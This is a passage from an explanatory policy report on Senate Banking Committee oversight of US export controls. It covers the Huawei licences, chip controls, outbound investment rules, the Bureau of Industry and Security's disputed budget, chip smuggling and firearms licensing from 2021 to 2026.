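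Axelrod also explained the $300 million penalty against Seagate for selling hard drives to Huawei. When BIS widened the foreign direct product rule in August 2020, two of the three companies that made such drives in quantity stopped selling to Huawei. Seagate kept selling for another year as Huawei's only supplier. Axelrod said the penalty was more than double Seagate's profit from the sales.

Hagerty asked Kendler why the administration was delaying wider export controls on Huawei. Reuters had reported that month that BIS had prepared rules to revoke licences for sales to the company, even for less sensitive technology, and that the administration had held back to protect relations with China after the balloon incident. *Hagerty Asks Why Biden Administration is Delaying Expanded Export Controls on Huawei* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2023) quotes Kendler as saying that "we do not have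 a draft rule in place at this time". When Hagerty asked whether anyone in the government had told her to back off, she did not answer yes or no, but said her office was analysing the issue. Hagerty accused the administration of trading away controls for high-level meetings in Beijing. In May 2024, almost a year after the exchange, Commerce revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm supply Huawei.

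Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Senate Banking Committee Grills Enforcement Leadership* reports that Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, described a "chilling atmosphere" among researchers of Chinese descent and asked Axelrod how BIS protected their civil rights. Axelrod cited a university outreach programme.

### Too many licences or too many controls?

Critics had made Hagerty's complaint for years. In August 2021 Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser under Trump, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that BIS should think like a national security agency, "not a trade promotion arm", according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Export Controls, CFIUS Resources Needed to Counter China*. The Huawei licensing data that the House released that autumn gave critics concrete evidence. At a House hearing in May 2023, a witness said that BIS had approved 91% of applications to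 send controlled technology to China in 2022. Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, put the approval rate for companies on the Entity List at 98%. Both figures appear in the Coalition for Prosperous America's *Biden's China Bans*.

The 91% looks inconsistent with Kendler's figure of 26% refused or returned, but the critics probably left out applications BIS had returned without a decision. Kendler's good general answer to both percentages was that approval rates can be high even under a strict policy, because companies rarely spend money applying for licences they expect BIS to refuse. BIS also publishes which items it will consider case by case for many listed companies, and exporters mostly apply for those.

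That explains the rates but doesn't address Hagerty's complaint. He objected to the policy itself, under which BIS would still consider sales of less sensitive technology to Huawei, and to continued exports to state-owned companies such as the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, which makes military aircraft.

By July 2024 Republicans on the committee were also raising the opposite objection, that controls could do harm. Scott cited a New York Federal Reserve study that he said found lower profits, job losses and "$130 billion in financial loss" from Biden's chip controls. Katie Britt of Alabama also cited the study and warned that unilateral US controls push Chinese companies to develop the technology themselves.

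The study, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han and colleagues, did find that American suppliers became less profitable and employed fewer people after BIS restricted their Chinese customers. But the $130 billion was a fall in the suppliers' stock-market value, not lost sales, and the study also covered restrictions from before Biden took office. Its main results concern American suppliers, so it is weaker evidence for Britt's point about Chinese innovation.

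The study found that suppliers dropped Chinese customers, including some that BIS had not restricted, but it found no evidence that they moved supply chains to the United States or to friendly countries. If that is right, export controls do not rebuild American industry by themselves, which was Brown's reason for wanting subsidies as well. He did not discuss the study at the hearing and left the reply to Kendler.

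She told Britt that BIS struggled with this balance every day. Its answer was to restrict only the most advanced chips and to get allies to do the same. In 2023 she had called this a "scalpel approach" and said the United States had no interest in cutting off ordinary trade with China. She also accepted part of Britt's argument, saying that acting without allies was like damming half a river and could encourage foreign manufacturers to design American parts out of their products.

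The extent of allied cooperation was less clear. Kendler said that Japan and the Netherlands had adopted controls on chipmaking tools comparable to the American ones. Van Hollen, who broadly supported the policy, understood that work with ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and Tokyo Electron of Japan had made less progress than expected. He asked when the United States would use the foreign direct product rule to compel cooperation. Kendler called the rule "a heavy measure" and offered to discuss it with him later.

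### Investment in China

Export controls cover goods, software and technical knowledge, but not money. An American venture fund can finance a Chinese chip startup, advise its managers and introduce it to customers without exporting anything that needs a licence. Outbound investment screening would let the government review or block such deals. Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, suggested this screening in August 2021, though he was then more worried about supply chains moving to China.

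Some members of Congress wanted to include outbound investment screening in the 2022 chip bill, and Toomey spent most of his opening statement at that July's hearing opposing it. He called the idea "outbound CFIUS", after the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. He feared it would give the president power over almost any industry, and asked what problem it would solve that export controls did not. Estevez then told him that BIS could already block technology transfers to China through joint ventures. This was a fair point about technology, but it didn't address money and business advice.

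SIFMA states in the headline points of its summary that Brown, as well as Toomey, spoke against including the provision in the bill. This is probably a mistake, because the same summary later attributes the objection only to Toomey, and Brown's prepared statement does not mention outbound investment. He may have departed from that statement, however. The printed record, the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing national security and foreign policy through export controls* (2022), S. Hrg. 117-740, would show whether he spoke against the provision.

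Congress passed the chip bill without the screening provision. In September Brown chaired a hearing on the idea, published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Examining Outbound Investment* (2022). John Cornyn, a Texas Republican who was working with Casey on a bill, told the committee that legislation would be better than an executive order, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *Senate Banking Committee Debates U.S. Corporate Investment in China*.

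By May 2023 Brown was describing their bill in its sponsors' terms, as a way to close "a gap in our existing national security authorities". Federal Financial Analytics noted that he did not endorse it or any of the other bills he listed. When Brown asked about the gap, Rosen said the Treasury had no effective tool for stopping such investment. Rosen told Menendez a programme should target money that comes with expertise, in fields such as advanced chips, AI and quantum computing.

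That July the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add a milder version of the Casey–Cornyn bill to its annual defence bill. The amendment would have required companies to notify the government of certain investments. House negotiators resisted, and the final law left it out. In August 2023 Biden ordered the Treasury to set up its own programme.

In July 2024 Brown praised the Treasury's planned outbound investment programme as a way to understand and stop investments that build up China's military. He asked Grant Harris, a Commerce official, why it covered only certain sectors. Harris said the administration wanted to catch cases such as American venture capital in a Chinese AI startup without disrupting other investment. Brown had chaired a hearing on the idea in September 2022, and SIFMA's headline is weak evidence that he ever opposed it. The Treasury's rule took effect on 2 January 2025, the day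 before his term ended, and Congress put outbound restrictions into law in December 2025.

### Chinese connected vehicles

Brown closed the July 2024 hearing by mentioning the CAR Act, a bill he had just introduced, aimed at Chinese connected vehicles, which are cars that exchange data through mobile networks, satellites or Wi-Fi. He called them a threat to national security and to Americans' privacy, and wanted to act before more of them reached American roads. He told Kendler he hoped that she and her colleagues would work with him.

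Besides security, Brown was concerned about the American car industry. In April he had asked Biden to ban Chinese electric vehicles outright, calling them an existential threat to the industry. Kendler was not the obvious official to ask, because she oversaw exports. A separate BIS office handles foreign technology entering the country, under emergency powers rather than ECRA.

BIS had begun work on connected vehicles before Brown introduced his bill. It asked for public comments in March 2024, proposed a rule in September and issued the final version in January 2025. The rule bans passenger cars whose connection or automated-driving software comes from companies with specified ties to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. A ban on connection hardware follows in model year 2030. Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell new connected cars in the United States from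 model year 2027, even if they build them there. The software ban was due to start affecting new cars in 2026, when the first model-year 2027 vehicles would go on sale.

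## The dispute over the Bureau's money and enforcement

The controls on Russia and China gave the Bureau far more to do, and senators soon began asking whether it could handle the work. At the July 2022 hearing, Brown and Cortez Masto asked Estevez what else he needed to deal with China. According to SIFMA, he said he had the authorities he needed but could use more technologists and enforcement officers and a larger budget for tools.

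He qualified the point about authorities almost immediately, saying that a rule that stops Americans from supporting China's military should also cover its intelligence and surveillance agencies. Congress provided for something like this in the defence act for fiscal 2023, which became law in December 2022. BIS proposed rules to carry it out 19 months later, on the morning of Brown's hearing of 25 July 2024. By then the argument was mostly about money, but Kendler used the hearing to ask for still more authority, including power to control remote access to data centres, which lets foreign customers use restricted chips without importing them.

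### The January hearing and the letter to Biden

At a hearing on 18 January 2024 about competition with China in emerging technology, Brown said in his opening statement, published by the Senate Banking Committee, that the Bureau's export control budget was "roughly the same as it was a decade ago", despite its growing workload. He credited the point to Commerce Secretary Raimondo.

The witnesses wanted more money for analysis in particular, according to Nextgov's *Enhanced analytics can make tech export controls more effective, experts say*. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said Commerce needed independent information so that it did not rely only on industry. Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund wanted officials to track smuggling networks with AI and data science. She also said the government had no good way to work out how a new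 control would affect American companies or China's own capacity. Six months later, Scott and Britt argued with Kendler about those effects.

On 6 February, Brown and three other Democrats on the committee, Jack Reed, Menendez and Mark Warner, asked Biden for "a significant increase" in funding for export controls in his fiscal 2025 budget request. Their letter, which appears in the Senate Banking Committee's *Brown, Colleagues Press President to Boost Funding for Export Controls, National Security* (2024), does not specify an amount. It also quotes Raimondo's original wording, which was stronger than Brown's: BIS had "the same budget today as it had a decade ago" but double the licence applications.

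Biden then requested $223 million, up 17% from $191 million in each of the previous two years, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Eztevez asks Hill for funds to meet workload*. The earlier letter may have had little influence on the request, since the White House has usually settled most of it by February.

### Was the budget flat?

Raimondo's claim was wrong. In *Export Controls* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the appropriations. The table uses the report's figures, with 2013 dollar amounts calculated from the increases it gives.

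| | 2013 | 2023 or 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | about $94 million | $191 million | +104% |
| Appropriation in 2024 dollars | about $125 million | $191 million | +52% |
| Positions in export administration, which includes licensing | 217 | 218 | almost none |
| Positions in enforcement | 171 | 247 | +44% |
| Licence applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | +53% |
| Additions to the Entity List in the year | 185 | 465 | +151% |
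| End-use checks | 1,033 | 1,509 | +46% |
| Requests to classify an item | 5,577 | 3,700 | −34% |

Others in the debate made similar mistakes. BIS's budget had grown by half over the last decade, after adjusting for inflation. But when Cortez Masto said at the July 2024 hearing that she understood BIS had received no increase since 2010, Kendler answered "That is right", and added that over the last decade the budget had "barely kept up with inflation".

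Brown's claim was slightly stronger because he had spoken only of the export control budget, and some of the new money went elsewhere. In fiscal 2023, BIS used $26 million to set up and run the office responsible for its rule on Chinese connected vehicles. Even without that money, the 2024 budget was about 75% larger than in 2013, or roughly 30% larger after inflation.

There were two better arguments for more money. The first was that the Bureau's budget was $191 million in both 2023 and 2024, which was a cut in real terms. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, had already found in November 2022 that the budget had fallen in real terms since 2020, as Communications Today reported. It also found that nearly 90% of the increase the Bureau was then seeking would cover inflation and missions unrelated to export controls.

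The other argument was about staffing. The part of BIS that reviews licences had only one more position in 2024 than in 2013, but it processed 50 percent more applications. Raimondo would have been right to say that the licensing staff was about the same size as a decade earlier.

Kendler gave higher workload figures than GAO did. In her written testimony for the Senate Banking Committee's July 2024 hearing, she reported more than 42,000 applications a year, up from just under 26,000 in 2013. The increase is roughly 60%, though she also described it as nearly a doubling. GAO's totals may be lower because they cover only applications that officers reviewed and approved. Kendler added that exports under BIS licences had grown by about 222% over the decade, and that the enforcement office had only 150 agents.

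Her first choice for new money was replacing BIS's computer systems from 2006 and 2008, which she said would cost roughly $100 million. The old systems also hindered oversight by making BIS slow to answer questions from Congress. But GAO found that the administration's 2025 request included only $3.5 million to begin modernizing them. Senators who wanted to pay for the replacement would have had to approve far more than Biden had requested.

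### Seventy distributors

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked about chip smuggling at the July 2024 hearing. The Wall Street Journal had found at least 70 distributors offering restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China. Some were selling servers with eight chips each for about $300,000. Kennedy also cited an estimate from the Center for a New American Security that 12,500 AI chips had reached China.

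Kennedy first questioned Rosen, who said that export controls were Commerce's responsibility. He then asked Kendler several times whether she had known about the distributors before he raised them, but she never answered yes or no. She said that BIS would put such sellers on the Entity List and that her enforcement colleagues would investigate. She offered to connect Kennedy with those colleagues, but Axelrod, who supervised them, was not a witness this time.

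Brown eventually cut in to say that Kennedy had made his point and that he shared Kennedy's concerns. "I think this is one reason why BIS needs more funds," he said. Kennedy replied that he didn't think BIS needed more money. He said it needed people who "talk to each other and know how to use an internet" and could read the Wall Street Journal.

Brown missed a chance for oversight when he let a simple question from Kennedy go unanswered. Kennedy had asked whether the Bureau knew of an open market in the chips it was supposed to control. In his own earlier turn, Brown had questioned the other three witnesses but not Kendler.

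Kennedy's view has more support than his manner suggested. The Bureau's budget had doubled, and about 9% of its positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024. GAO found that BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016. BIS gave GAO a new assessment of its staffing needs but did not include the model behind the numbers. Anyone asked to vote for more agents could reasonably want to know how many the Bureau needed and why.

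GAO also found that officials had trouble sharing information between the Bureau and other departments. It did not examine sharing between the Bureau's own licensing and enforcement staff. BIS keeps its reports on how far it can trust particular foreign buyers on a classified site that only a limited number of people at Defense and Energy can open. Officials in those departments sometimes recommended refusing an application just to trigger a dispute, which would let them see more of the file. Defense also said BIS had removed agreed conditions from seven licences without consulting anyone. BIS acknowledged doing so for five, and said the conditions were redundant or irrelevant. Better computers would help departments share information, but would not stop BIS from removing conditions without consultation.

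But bringing a case is harder than finding an advertisement. An agent has to work out who shipped the chips and from where, and usually has to show that the exporter knew what was going on. Much of the evidence is abroad, where BIS had very few people. Kessler said it had 12 export control officers overseas, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Gregory Dunlap, who used to run the Bureau's Los Angeles field office, thought more money would let agents finish investigations faster and look at more exporters, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025).

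The strongest support for Brown came from the next administration. Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Agency heads nearly always want bigger budgets, but Kessler worked for an administration that was cutting staff across much of the government.

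Smuggling also turned out to be a bigger problem than Kennedy's figure implied. In June 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because nobody can count the chips directly. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. (On the same day, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China.)

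Brown was probably right that BIS needed more agents. But without a plan showing what a larger force would do, his argument rested on a false claim about the budget and was easy to dismiss.

### Guns

Commerce took over firearms licensing in 2020, which added to the Bureau's workload and brought it complaints from both sides. In July 2022, Warren said weapons exports had risen 30% since the transfer. She urged Commerce to follow Biden's stated aims on human rights.

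At the July 2024 hearing, Scott attacked the Commerce Department for tightening its rules that year. He said it had revoked thousands of licences and that the industry was reportedly losing over $500 million a year. M.G. Suber & Associates, a small South Carolina company, had lost licences worth more than $71 million. Scott said its customers included the Ecuadorian police and military, who bought from Brazil, the Czech Republic and China instead.

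Kendler replied that the presumption of denial applied only to non-government buyers in 36 countries that the State Department considered high-risk. If so, it should not have affected sales to Ecuador's police. The refusals Scott read aloud cited the State Department's arms regulations, not the Bureau's, though neither he nor Kendler pointed this out. These refusals are therefore poor evidence against the Bureau, but they don't settle whether Commerce was right to revoke the other licences.

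A February 2025 GAO report gave Warren's concern some support, finding that staffing gaps, limited training and insufficient data were hampering Commerce's checks on exported firearms. BIS nevertheless rescinded the 2024 rule in September 2025. Brown stayed out of the dispute at the 2024 hearing and turned to the Defense Production Act after Scott finished.

### Money and oversight after Brown

Congress never provided the $223 million. In March 2025 it passed a stopgap law that kept BIS at its 2024 level of $191 million for the rest of the fiscal year, but the Bureau soon appeared to have lost part of that. BIS could spend $20 million of it only if the president formally designated that money as emergency funding. A White House budget record in OpenOMB's *Operations and Administration* shows that Trump did not. The $20 million was part of roughly $3 billion that the White House blocked across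 the government, according to Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025).

The decision led to the committee's first clash over BIS under the new administration. On 26 March it asked Russell Vought, the White House budget director, to explain how the Bureau could do its job without the money. Export Compliance Manager's *Mixed messaging or mission pivot?* (2025) attributes the letter to the committee as a whole, though Democrats probably wrote it. Vought had not replied by 21 April. The magazine also reported that most of the Bureau's senior leaders had taken forced early retirement, and it quoted Axelrod, by then in private practice, as saying that fewer agents and analysts generally means less enforcement. (It repeated a version of the old claim as well, that the budget had not risen in nearly a decade.)

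Another record on OpenOMB shows that the administration moved $19.1 million to BIS from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to support Trump's trade policy. The transfer offset nearly all of the blocked money, leaving the Bureau less than $1 million short.

Trump then asked for far more than Biden had. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) sought $303 million and 830 positions, mostly to expand enforcement. The House Appropriations Committee proposed the full amount (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025), but the Senate committee approved only $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). Congress settled on $235 million (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026). That was 23% more than the year before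 but only about two-fifths of the increase the administration wanted.

The administration asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, including 290 more enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Kessler told the House that the request would raise enforcement spending from $122 million to $301 million and the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, argued that the new agents would pay for themselves in fines. That is possible in a good year, since the Seagate penalty alone was larger than the Bureau's whole budget in 2023, but that penalty was a record.

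Kessler had much less faith in the multilateral regimes than Brown did. At a staff meeting in early 2025, he reportedly called the multilateral system "less effective and less relevant" and said the United States would decide what controls it wanted from its allies and then get them.

The committee discussed chips again on 11 June 2026, at a hearing on AI that Scott chaired. Feith (2026), who had worked on technology and national security at the White House, argued in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* that export controls were important to keeping America's lead over China. Members of both parties warned that the United States could lose its technological edge, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). Traders Union's *Senate banking panel hearing highlights AI security and financial risks* reports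 that Warren complained that advanced AI chips were still reaching China and said Congress needed to move faster on oversight. Kennedy had made much the same complaint about the chips two years earlier, when Warren's party ran the Bureau.
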